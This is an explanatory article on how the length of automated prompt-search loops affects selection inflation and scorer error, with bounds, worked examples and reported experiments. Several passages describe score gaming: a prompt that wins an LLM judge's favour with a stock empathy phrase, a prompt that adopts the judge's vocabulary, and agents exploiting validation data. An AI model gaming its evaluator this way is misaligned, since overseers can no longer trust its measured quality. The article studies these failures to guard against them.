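# Iteration caps and early stopping in prompt search against an imperfect score

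## How a prompt-search loop works and why its length matters

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. In most products, part of this text is a system prompt, a set of instructions that stays the same across users and describes the model's job and manner. The wording of a prompt can substantially affect how well the model performs. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

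A prompt-search loop automates the search for such wordings. It proposes changes to a prompt, scores them, keeps some and repeats. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the prompt with the highest average score over a set of test items. Nobody can compute that prompt exactly, because there are far too many possible texts to try, so practical methods search step by step and stop at some point.

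The length of a prompt search affects the quality of its result as well as its computing cost. The score only approximates the quality people care about, and a longer search has more chances to find a prompt that scores better than it performs. A limit on the search therefore acts as a regulariser, giving up some apparent improvement so that the rest is more likely to be real.

### One loop, step by step

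Suppose a company that sells internet routers wants a better system prompt for its support assistant. The loop starts from a seed prompt, here a single sentence that an employee wrote. The company also picks 16 old support tickets as the selection set, the finite set of items on which the loop compares prompts.

The task model is the model that answers the tickets. A second language model, the proposer, receives the current prompt, a description of the job and a few tickets that the assistant handled badly, and writes four new versions of the prompt, called candidates. The task model answers all 16 tickets with each candidate, and a scorer grades the replies. Here the scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that uses a marking guide to pass or fail each reply. The share of replies that pass is the candidate's proxy score, which the loop is meant to raise.

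Next comes acceptance. The prompt that the loop currently keeps is the incumbent, which at the start is the seed. Write $r(c,x)=1$ if the reply to ticket $x$ under prompt $c$ passes, and $0$ if it fails. The measured gain of a candidate $c'$ over the incumbent $c$ on $n$ tickets is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(c',x_i)-r(c,x_i)\right].$$

Tickets that both prompts pass, or both fail, don't affect the measured gain. If a candidate passes three tickets that the incumbent fails, and fails one that the incumbent passes, its measured gain is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. Greedy acceptance makes the candidate with the largest measured gain the new incumbent if that gain is above zero. The loop then runs another round from the new incumbent, on the same 16 tickets, until it reaches a cap or stops finding better candidates. The last incumbent becomes the assistant's system prompt.

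Apart from the judge, this loop is nearly the same as the one Hu and Tang (2026) studied in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their proposer also read four failures and wrote four rewrites each round, and they also reused one selection set throughout, as most systems do. Some other designs have a model infer the seed prompt from examples, as Ramnath and colleagues describe, and some replace the judge with plain accuracy, human feedback, or a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is).

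Sixteen tickets is a small set, but DSPy, a software library for building and tuning programs around language models, advises its users that five or ten inputs can be enough to start with. Cost is one reason to keep a search small, since the task model has to answer every ticket again for every candidate. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* page, a single run of GEPA or MIPROv2, two popular search methods, can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls.

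### How four optimisers propose and select

OPRO, a method from Yang and colleagues, gives the proposer a list of earlier prompts in ascending order of score, with their scores and a few sample problems, and asks for a prompt that scores higher. Each step produces up to eight new prompts, which join the list with their scores. The search ends at a step limit or when new prompts stop scoring higher.

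GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a score and a record of several attempts on a small batch of items, including the reasoning, tool calls and written feedback such as compiler errors. The proposer uses these to revise the prompt. If the revision beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on the whole selection set. GEPA draws the next parent from the prompts that do best on at least one item, after dropping any that another prompt beats on some items and matches on the rest. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

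MIPROv2 is a successor to MIPRO, the optimiser that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues presented in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). Both versions first generate a set of instructions and worked examples, then search for the best combination with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of past ones. MIPRO runs these trials on small random batches, periodically runs a full evaluation of the combination with the best average score, and returns the combination that scores highest in a full evaluation. DSPy distributes MIPROv2 with light, medium and heavy budget settings.

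*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) imitates the way neural networks learn from their errors, but uses written criticism instead of numbers. One model call criticises the reply, another turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt to follow the advice. This update step does not compare scores, so any test of whether to accept the new prompt takes place outside it.

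These differences affect what a longer search can do. In OPRO, a prompt that scores higher than it deserves becomes an example for later prompts. MIPRO writes all its instructions before the trials begin, so further trials can select a bad instruction but can't create a worse one.

### Prompts, weights and sampled answers

Alignment means bringing a language model's behaviour into line with what humans want. Inference-time alignment does this while the model is in use, without changing its weights, and prompt search is one way to do it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares prompt search with two other ways of pushing a system towards a higher score.

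Training changes the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, adjusts them so that answers with high reward become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. It leaves the weights and instructions unchanged, but the model has to generate n answers every time someone asks a question.

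A prompt search costs money once, and it produces a text that people can read, compare with the previous version and withdraw. But if the search picks an instruction that scores higher than it should, that instruction goes into every later conversation, whereas the same mistake in best-of-n gives one user a bad answer. Reading the prompt is only a partial safeguard because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may change very little.

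*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an alignment paper, used prompt search to get several language models to write short reflections, with citations, on the values at stake in a document. The researchers first revised an LLM judge until it matched human accept-or-reject decisions about 80% of the time, though Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, reached only 0.55. They then froze the judge and had an agent develop a separate prompt for each writing model. The agent generated reflections on a new, much larger sample of documents, had the judge score them, inspected the failures, edited the prompt and tried again. Each prompt took up to about ten revisions.

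The most common reason for rejection was that a model named a concern in its analysis but failed to cite it in the reflection, a real fault that a prompt can fix. The large sample also reduced the effect of chance. But the judge had disagreed with the human reviewers on roughly one decision in five, and freezing it kept whatever caused those disagreements in place for every revision.

*Align-Pro*, by Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes a method that falls between prompt search and training. The model that answers is frozen, but a second model is trained to rewrite the user's prompt and is penalised for departing from its own starting behaviour. The penalty can be set anywhere from so strong that the rewriter does not change at all to so weak that only the reward matters. A plain prompt-search loop has no such penalty, so a limit on its length has to provide part of the same restraint.

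### Two ways for a score to mislead

The router company wants customers to get correct and useful help. Its best available measure of this is a gold judgement, such as ratings by experienced support staff, though they make mistakes too. The loop does not optimise this gold judgement. The company also keeps a held-out set of 1,000 tickets, which it does not use to propose or select prompts.

Suppose two candidates, A and B, each produce good replies to 75% of tickets by the staff's ratings, the same as the seed. On the selection set, each passes 14 of 16 tickets (87.5%) while the seed passes 12 (75%), so each looks 12.5 points better than the seed.

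Candidate A was lucky, because these 16 tickets happen to suit its wording. The judge agrees with the staff on every reply A produces. Candidate B makes the assistant open every reply with "I completely understand your frustration", and this phrase leads the judge to pass half of the bad replies as well as all the good ones. Since 25% of B's replies are bad, its pass rate on any large batch of tickets is 75% + 12.5% = 87.5%. The table gives the long-run averages for the held-out tickets.

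| Candidate | Judge, 16 selection tickets | Judge, held-out tickets | Staff, held-out tickets | Selection inflation | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lucky draw) | 87.5% | 75% | 75% | 12.5 points | 0 |
| B (favoured phrase) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 0 | 12.5 points |

Selection inflation is a prompt's score on the selection set minus its score on held-out items under the same scorer. Scorer error is the disagreement between the scorer and the gold judgement that remains however many items one scores. If $S_{\text{sel}}$ and $S_{\text{held}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the two sets and $G$ is the staff's pass rate on the held-out tickets, the total overstatement splits into the two parts:

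$$S_{\text{sel}}-G=(S_{\text{sel}}-S_{\text{held}})+(S_{\text{held}}-G).$$

A real prompt can suffer from both at once. The loop has no means of telling them apart, since all it has is $S_{\text{sel}}$.

Fresh tickets expose A immediately, because the judge's pass rate drops back to 75%. They don't expose B, because the phrase works as well on new tickets as on old ones, and adding more tickets would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Wahi makes the same distinction: new inputs can reveal that a prompt has memorised particular cases, while a new evaluator can reveal a shortcut that works on the old evaluator. In a production system Wahi describes, a changed prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Hu and Tang's term "gold set" can be confusing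 here, because their 600 held-out items test for luck in the selection set and don't check the scorer against a second opinion.

Both problems tend to grow with the length of the search. Suppose no rewrite improves on the seed, and every candidate has a true pass rate of 75%. Each candidate then has about a 20% chance of passing 14 or more of the 16 tickets. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one candidate does so is 58% after one round of four candidates and 99% after five rounds. Real candidates share tickets and much of their wording, which lowers these figures somewhat. The chance that the search finds the judge's favourite phrase depends on how often the proposer produces it. If one rewrite in fifty contains the phrase, the chance that it appears at least once is about one in three with twenty candidates and 87% with a hundred. A larger selection set reduces the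 first problem but does not affect the second.

Real improvements can become scarce as the search continues. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence seed often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the incumbent on held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final score of their greedy loops was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. The shortest search still isn't necessarily best, because a cap of zero rounds would have excluded the useful first rewrite.

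Anyone who sets a limit therefore faces three questions. The first is what the limit measures, since ten rounds of forty candidates optimize much harder against the same judge than ten rounds of four. The second is when to stop the search if gold judgements are expensive or missing. The third is whether a limit that worked for one combination of proposer, task model and judge still works after one of them is replaced.

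## What rounds, candidates and scoring calls measure

An iteration cap limits a count, such as rounds, candidates or scoring calls (one scoring call grades one reply). It is meant to limit optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the search favours prompts with a high proxy score. A cap does this reliably only if pressure rises with the count in a known way. A simple formula describes this relationship for best-of-n sampling. Prompt search has no such formula, but counting can still show how far chance in the selection set can distort the loop's choice of prompts.

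### Best-of-n sampling

Returning the highest-scoring of n replies moves a model away from its starting behaviour. Researchers usually measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the model originally gives reply $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability after the change, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

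The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends almost entirely on n. Let $u$ be the share of the model's ordinary replies that score no higher than a given reply. For an ordinary reply, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between the two is

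$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. The replies that best-of-4 returns are, on a geometric average, about 1.9 times as likely as they were before selection. For best-of-256, the factor is about 95.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when every output is improbable enough that n draws rarely repeat one.

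Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat n, the number of replies drawn in best-of-n, as a setting that raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. In that sense n measures optimisation pressure, but only for a fixed selection rule. They also study soft best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A parameter controls how much the score matters. At zero, the rule ignores the score, so the model's behaviour doesn't change even with 256 draws. At very high values, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n.

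A bound on KL divergence also limits the damage from scorer error. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors on individual replies all lie within a range of width $M$, a change of $d$ nats can increase the average overstatement by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. The router company's judge sometimes passes a bad reply but never fails a good one, so $M=1$. The guarantee holds whichever replies the judge gets wrong, but it is weak. It allows up to 56 points of extra overstatement for best-of-4 and 96 points for best-of-16, and it rules out nothing for best-of-256.

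### Why the bound does not carry over to prompts

Best-of-n can only return replies that the model already produces under its existing prompt. This makes any given reply at most n times as likely as before, while a new prompt can increase a reply's likelihood by more than that.

Suppose the router assistant's seed prompt leads it to write "I completely understand your frustration" in one reply out of a thousand. Best-of-16 can raise that share to 1.6% at most. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can raise it to nearly 100%. If every reply contains the phrase, the KL divergence from the seed prompt's replies is at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The best-of-n bound doesn't reach 6.9 nats until n is about 2,700. The prompt loop could reach that divergence in one round with one candidate. Another loop might score 80 candidates, reject them all and return the seed prompt unchanged.

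Part of the bound still applies within a single round. If the proposer writes K candidates independently, keeping the highest-scoring one is best-of-K sampling over prompts, and the same formula limits how far the choice departs from the proposer's usual output. We can infer little from this about the distance from the seed, because the proposer's usual output may behave very differently from the seed. Wahi makes a similar point about systems that optimise a prompt and then apply best-of-n to the replies. In such systems, the bound holds relative to the optimised prompt, and the divergences of the separate stages can't simply be added to get the distance from the original prompt.

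Some loops limit the text instead, with a maximum prompt length or a maximum number of edits per round. Wahi calls such a limit an artifact constraint and contrasts it with a behavioural constraint, which limits how much the outputs change. The paper sets out a framework and reports no new experiments on language models, but this point doesn't depend on experiments. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it puts no useful limit on how differently the model behaves under them, and a short rule can still hard-code the answer to a particular case. Under an edit limit, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up over the rounds to a completely new prompt.

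A short prompt can exploit a scorer even if it can't teach a model a hard task. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a formal model of transformers (the type of network behind current language models), that a prompt much shorter than the task rarely lets a model solve a task that it couldn't solve without one. The paper attributes this to a short prompt having little effect on the later parts of a long answer. But the phrase that raises the judge's score comes at the start of the reply, where a short prompt can still have an effect, and the model doesn't have to solve the task to produce it.

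They also show that very long prompts can fail in a different way, by making the model give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token (a word or piece of a word). Making a prompt longer therefore doesn't steadily increase its useful effect.

A more direct way to limit changes in behaviour is to run the seed and incumbent prompts on a separate set of inputs and compare the replies. Wahi recommends doing this and also recording the prompt's total length and cumulative change. Exact KL divergence often can't be computed because it requires probabilities that hosted models may not provide, and estimates for long replies are noisy.

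Even an exact measure of how far behaviour has moved from the start would not show where the scorer is wrong. In an example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the scorer wrongly rewards one of them. A change in behaviour that moves 0.28 nats from the start makes the rewarded output rarer, while a change of only 0.013 nats does more harm because it raises that output's share from 33% to 40%.

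### What a loop can learn from its selection set

Selection inflation is easier to bound by counting, because it depends on how much information from the selection set can influence the choice of prompt. Suppose the proposer sees the current prompt and the job description but nothing about the selection tickets. The tickets then affect each round only by determining which of the K candidates the loop accepts, or whether it rejects them all. Each round therefore has K + 1 possible outcomes, and T rounds have at most $(K+1)^T$ possible sequences of outcomes.

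If the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance, each sequence of outcomes leads to one particular final prompt. In principle, someone could list every possible final prompt before drawing any selection tickets. The tickets only determine which of these prompts the loop returns.

For any one prompt on that list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the effect of luck. If the n selection tickets are independent draws from the same source as future tickets, the chance that the prompt's pass rate on them exceeds its long-run pass rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one prompt on the list is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), or $(K+1)^Te^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

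$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(K+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final prompt's score on the selection set is less than $\varepsilon$ above its long-run average under the same scorer. For 20 rounds of four candidates on 256 tickets, with $\delta=0.05$, the calculation is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{20\ln 5+\ln 20}{512}}=\sqrt{\frac{32.2+3.0}{512}}\approx 0.26,$$

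or 26 percentage points. With only 16 tickets the result is 105 points, which guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 5 points would take about 7,000 tickets.

The argument comes from adaptive data analysis, the study of choosing each analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones on the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved the general version, which says that if each possible output of an analysis, fixed in advance, has at most a probability $\beta$ of being misleading, then an analysis with $m$ possible outputs ends in a misleading one with probability at most $m\beta$. When the analysis has several steps, the numbers of possible outputs at each step multiply, which produces the power of T.

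We can express the same quantity in bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the scorer, so picking the best of eight runs conveys at most three. Twenty rounds with five outcomes each convey at most about 46 bits. The number of bits limits how much of the apparent improvement can come from chance in the test items. It doesn't limit the real improvement, because a single bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a very poor one.

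The bound also does not account for scorer error, because its derivation uses the same judge for the selection tickets and all future ones. Even if the bound were zero, the selected prompt could still be exploiting a phrase that the judge overrates.

Counting possible texts instead of decisions gives a much looser bound. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) starts with such a bound, covering every prompt of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token prompt adds 200 × ln 50,000, or about 2,160, to the top of the fraction. The 20 rounds of four candidates added 32, about as much as a three-token text would. On 256 tickets, the bound for 200-token prompts would exceed 200 points.

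*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes the same difficulty with small samples. Both papers get tighter bounds by giving plausible prompts a higher probability in advance, so an ordinary English instruction loosens the bound less than a random string of tokens does. Longer prompts still tend to loosen it more. Yu and colleagues likewise prove that the number of test items needed for a prompt's results to generalise grows in proportion to the prompt's length, apart from smaller terms. A length limit can therefore reduce selection inflation even though it doesn't limit behaviour.

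### Where the counting bound is loose and where it fails

26 points is far too pessimistic for ordinary loops. Hu and Tang ran greedy loops of exactly this size, drawing the proposer's failure examples from a separate pool, and the final scores were only 1 to 5 points above held-out accuracy.

The difference arises partly because the union bound adds the risks of about 95 trillion possible final prompts as if each went wrong separately. Real rewrites of one instruction share most of their wording and pass or fail many of the same tickets, so chance tends to raise their scores together. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the widest possible spread in the results, which occurs when the pass rate is near 50%. If a prompt passes 90% of tickets, its score varies much less.

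Most of the counted sequences are also very unlikely or impossible. Under greedy acceptance on a fixed set of tickets, each new incumbent must pass at least one more ticket than the last. A loop that starts with 12 passes out of 16 can accept at most four changes, however many rounds it runs.

A tighter bound can account for this if the loop limits the number of accepted changes in advance. If the loop must stop after the third acceptance, 20 rounds of four candidates allow only 76,081 sequences, and the bound on 256 tickets falls from 26 points to 17. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this kind of count for AI agents that write and improve machine-learning code. The agents could submit up to 50 models and make up to seven improvements, measured on 5,000 validation examples. The resulting bound was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points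 for the seventh improvement.

In these runs the agents learned only whether each submission beat the best one so far, yet they did as well as or better than agents that received the full numerical score. If this also holds for prompt loops, hiding the scores would be a safeguard that is easy to add. But the agents were training models and had thousands of validation examples, so the result may not transfer to a proposer that works from 16 tickets.

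The bound becomes too loose to be useful when the proposer receives more information. OPRO, for example, shows its proposer the scores of the best earlier prompts. If a proposer sees the exact number of passes for four candidates on 256 tickets, each round has more than four billion possible outcomes instead of five, and the bound after 20 rounds rises to 93 points.

Failure examples are a bigger problem. There are about 175 million ways to choose four tickets out of 256, even before counting what the tickets contain. Once the proposer reads their text, or a written critique of the replies, the derivation no longer applies, because the possible prompts can't be listed in advance. A prompt may quote a ticket that nobody had seen when the list was made.

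Hu and Tang's first experiments drew the failure examples from the selection set itself. Their main study used a separate pool of 256 items, so that changing the size of the selection set would not also change what the proposer could read. This separation also keeps the counting argument valid. For the same reason, the task model must not have been trained on the selection items, because its weights could then contain information about them that a count of prompts or decisions would leave out.

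Bertran and colleagues also tested what happens without this separation by giving their agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. To see which gains were real, they had another model compress each strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data alone. Strategies that did not exploit the validation data mostly still worked when compressed to 32 tokens, while the gains from exploiting it disappeared.

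### The comparison with early stopping in gradient descent

The idea that limiting iterations acts as a regulariser comes from numerical optimisation, where it has been proved in some cases. The clearest case is least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising the squared prediction error. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Ridge regression instead solves for the coefficients directly, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large ones. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods.

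The comparison is easiest to follow one direction at a time. Let $s$ be the variance of the input data along a given direction. Small values of $s$ mean that the data say little about that direction, so a full fit there would mostly pick up noise. Ridge regression and gradient descent each fit only a share of what ordinary least squares would:

$$\text{ridge: }\frac{s}{s+\lambda},\qquad \text{gradient descent after time } t:\ 1-e^{-ts}.$$

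Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps. If $\lambda=1/t$, gradient descent and ridge regression behave alike. At $t=10$, ridge fits 91% of a direction with $s=1$ and gradient descent fits almost 100%, while for a direction with $s=0.01$ the shares are 9% and 10%. Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty that shrinks as $t$ grows. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient descent's expected error in the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty.

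The amount of regularisation depends on the step size as well as the number of steps. After $k$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the fitted share is $1-(1-\epsilon s)^k$. Ten steps fit about 10% of the direction when $\epsilon s=0.01$, but a single step fits all of it when $\epsilon s=1$, so early stopping can't hold any of it back. Ali and colleagues therefore require $\epsilon$ to be less than $1/s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest value of $s$.

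The starting point matters too, because stopping early keeps the coefficients close to it. When they start at zero, stopping early is equivalent to penalizing large coefficients. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the analysis to any starting point and any schedule of step sizes. It separately examines whether stopping early helps, and finds that sometimes it doesn't.

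A prompt-search loop has no step size or set of directions. One rewrite may change a comma and the next may replace the whole prompt, so no formula converts ten rounds into a penalty of a given strength. The loop also isn't guaranteed to learn strong, general patterns before weak, accidental ones. Hu and Tang's loops did behave somewhat as if they learned in that order, since the first rewrite often helped and later ones rarely did, but that result comes from particular models, tasks and one-sentence seeds.

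Two weaker parts of the analogy still hold. A shorter search has fewer possible final prompts, so the counting bound is tighter. A loop that stops early also has fewer chances to move away from its seed prompt, which helps only if that prompt was good.

### Equal caps can allow different amounts of search

A loop with T rounds, K candidates per round and n selection items makes about $T\times K\times n$ scoring calls, so very different searches can use the same number of calls. Every loop in the table makes 20,480 calls, and the last column gives the counting bound with $\delta=0.05$.

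| Rounds | Candidates per round | Selection tickets | Candidates in total | Bound on selection inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 256 | 80 | 12 points |
| 20 | 4 | 256 | 80 | 26 points |
| 80 | 1 | 256 | 80 | 34 points |
| 20 | 16 | 64 | 320 | 68 points |
| 20 | 64 | 16 | 1,280 | none |

The first three loops also score the same number of candidates. The bound rises with the number of rounds because later candidates depend on earlier decisions, which increases the number of prompts the loop could end up with. The second, fourth and fifth loops all run for 20 rounds, but one scores 16 times as many candidates as another, on a sixteenth as many tickets. These bounds are worst-case limits and don't predict the actual inflation, but they show that a cap on rounds, candidates or calls alone leaves most of the search unspecified.

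Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA show the same effect in a real optimiser. With a budget of 2,250 scoring calls, GEPA built a pool of 91 candidate programs when it had 16 validation items, but only 9 when it had 256. At 1,000 calls, the 256-item version had found three candidates, and its proposer had reviewed failures a tenth as often as the 16-item version's.

Further trials may add almost nothing to the bound if an optimiser writes all its options in advance. Suppose MIPRO generates ten instructions and ten sets of worked examples without looking at the selection tickets. It can then return only one of 100 combinations. On 256 tickets the bound is 12 points whether the search runs 24 trials or 2,400, even if the search has access to every score. Extra trials can still make the search more likely to find the luckiest combination.

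Budgets in other units measure optimisation pressure even less directly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) allows a budget to be set in tokens, dollars, elapsed time or calls, depending on how people use the system. Each is a sensible way to control spending, but a token budget covers fewer candidates as prompts get longer. If a ticket and its reply take 500 tokens together, 10 million tokens cover about 65 candidates on 256 tickets with a 100-token system prompt, but only 24 with a 1,100-token one, before counting the proposer and the judge. A dollar budget buys twice as many calls when the price halves. A time limit allows more search on faster machines or when the loop scores candidates in parallel.

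## How choosing on a small test set inflates the score

The counting bound limits only the worst case. To estimate the expected inflation, Hu and Tang treat each round as a choice among noisy measurements. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, because a candidate comes first through luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

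### The overstatement in one round

Suppose a loop draws K candidates in a round. Let $\Delta_k$ be the true gain of candidate $k$ over the incumbent, meaning the difference in their pass rates over an unlimited supply of tickets, and let $\hat\Delta_k$ be the gain on the n selection tickets. Hu and Tang write

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

The true gains follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, which is negative if most rewrites do harm, and standard deviation $s$, which measures how much the rewrites differ in quality. The term $c$ is an error that all K candidates share, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same tickets. If the incumbent scored below its true quality on those tickets, every candidate looks better than it is. The last term, $\eta_k$, is the error specific to candidate $k$, with standard deviation $e_\eta$. All the terms are independent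 and normal, both errors have mean zero, and the loop has not used the tickets before.

The shared error raises or lowers all the measurements together, so it has no influence on which candidate comes first. That depends on $\Delta_k+\eta_k$, which has variance $\sigma^2=s^2+e_\eta^2$. The share of this variance that reflects real quality is

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}.$$

If a candidate measures some number of points above the average of its round, its expected true lead over that average is $h^2$ times as large. The best of K candidates measures $\sigma\kappa_K$ above the average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. Only $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$ of that lead is real. The rest is the expected overstatement:

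$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\Delta_{\text{best}}-\Delta_{\text{best}}\right]=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Animal breeders have long used the same relation to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring.

The size of $e_\eta$ depends on how often the candidates disagree. Hu and Tang set $e_\eta^2=v_{cc}/n$, where $v_{cc}$ is half the per-ticket variance of the difference between two candidates' results. If two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of tickets, that variance is 0.10 and $v_{cc}$ is 0.05. With this $v_{cc}$, four candidates, 16 tickets and a true spread $s$ of 2 points, $e_\eta=\sqrt{0.05/16}$, or 5.6 points, and $\sigma=\sqrt{2^2+5.6^2}$, or 5.9 points. Then $h^2$ is 0.11, and the overstatement is (1 − 0.11) × 5.9 × 1.03, or 5.4 points.

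| Selection tickets | $e_\eta$ | $\sigma$ | $h^2$ | Measured lead of the best candidate | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

All columns except the first and $h^2$ are in percentage points. More tickets shrink the overstatement and help the loop choose a better candidate. Going from four to sixteen candidates on 16 tickets raises the real lead from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but also raises the overstatement from 5.4 to 9.3.

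The formula applies to the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. Greedy acceptance keeps that candidate only if its measured gain is positive, which makes the bias worse when most rewrites do harm. Suppose the loop tests a single rewrite that is really 6 points worse than the incumbent, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 points. The rewrite has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the error averages 9 points, so the loop logs a 6-point loss as a gain of about 3 points.

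### What rewrites do to accuracy

Hu and Tang had two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, rewrite their own instructions, starting from seed prompts as plain as "Classify the question." The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents), and GSM8K. Each has known correct answers and a fixed scoring rule, so the experiments measure luck in the selection set with very little scorer error.

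Some runs also scored every candidate on the 600 held-out items, which gives each rewrite's true effect to within about 2 points. On TREC, between 75 and 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the seed. On Banking77 and GSM8K, no first-round rewrites improved on it in the main runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Later rewrites rarely helped, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, depending on the setting. Using a 14-billion-parameter proposer made little difference.

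These runs also test the formula. Hu and Tang repeatedly split the held-out items in two, picked each round's best candidate on one part, and measured its lead again on the other. With 16 items in the first part, 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Using the observed distribution of true effects instead of a normal distribution, the formula predicted this share with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

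Loops actually run on small sets are a harder test of the formula. Among changes that greedy loops accepted in their first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 selection items, compared with a predicted 9.0. It was 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). Predictions for particular tasks were sometimes far off, in both directions. On Banking77 with 16 items, the formula predicts 7.0 points and the loops overstated by 12.9, while on TREC with the smaller model, it predicts 5.9 and they overstated by 1.9. The formula can therefore estimate the general size of the problem but can't correct an individual result.

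### The pre-registered study

For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the first run, drew 600 new held-out items and ran each variant eight times. The table shows the selection inflation of the greedy loops' final prompts after 20 rounds of four candidates, and these prompts' held-out gain over the seed.

| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
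|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

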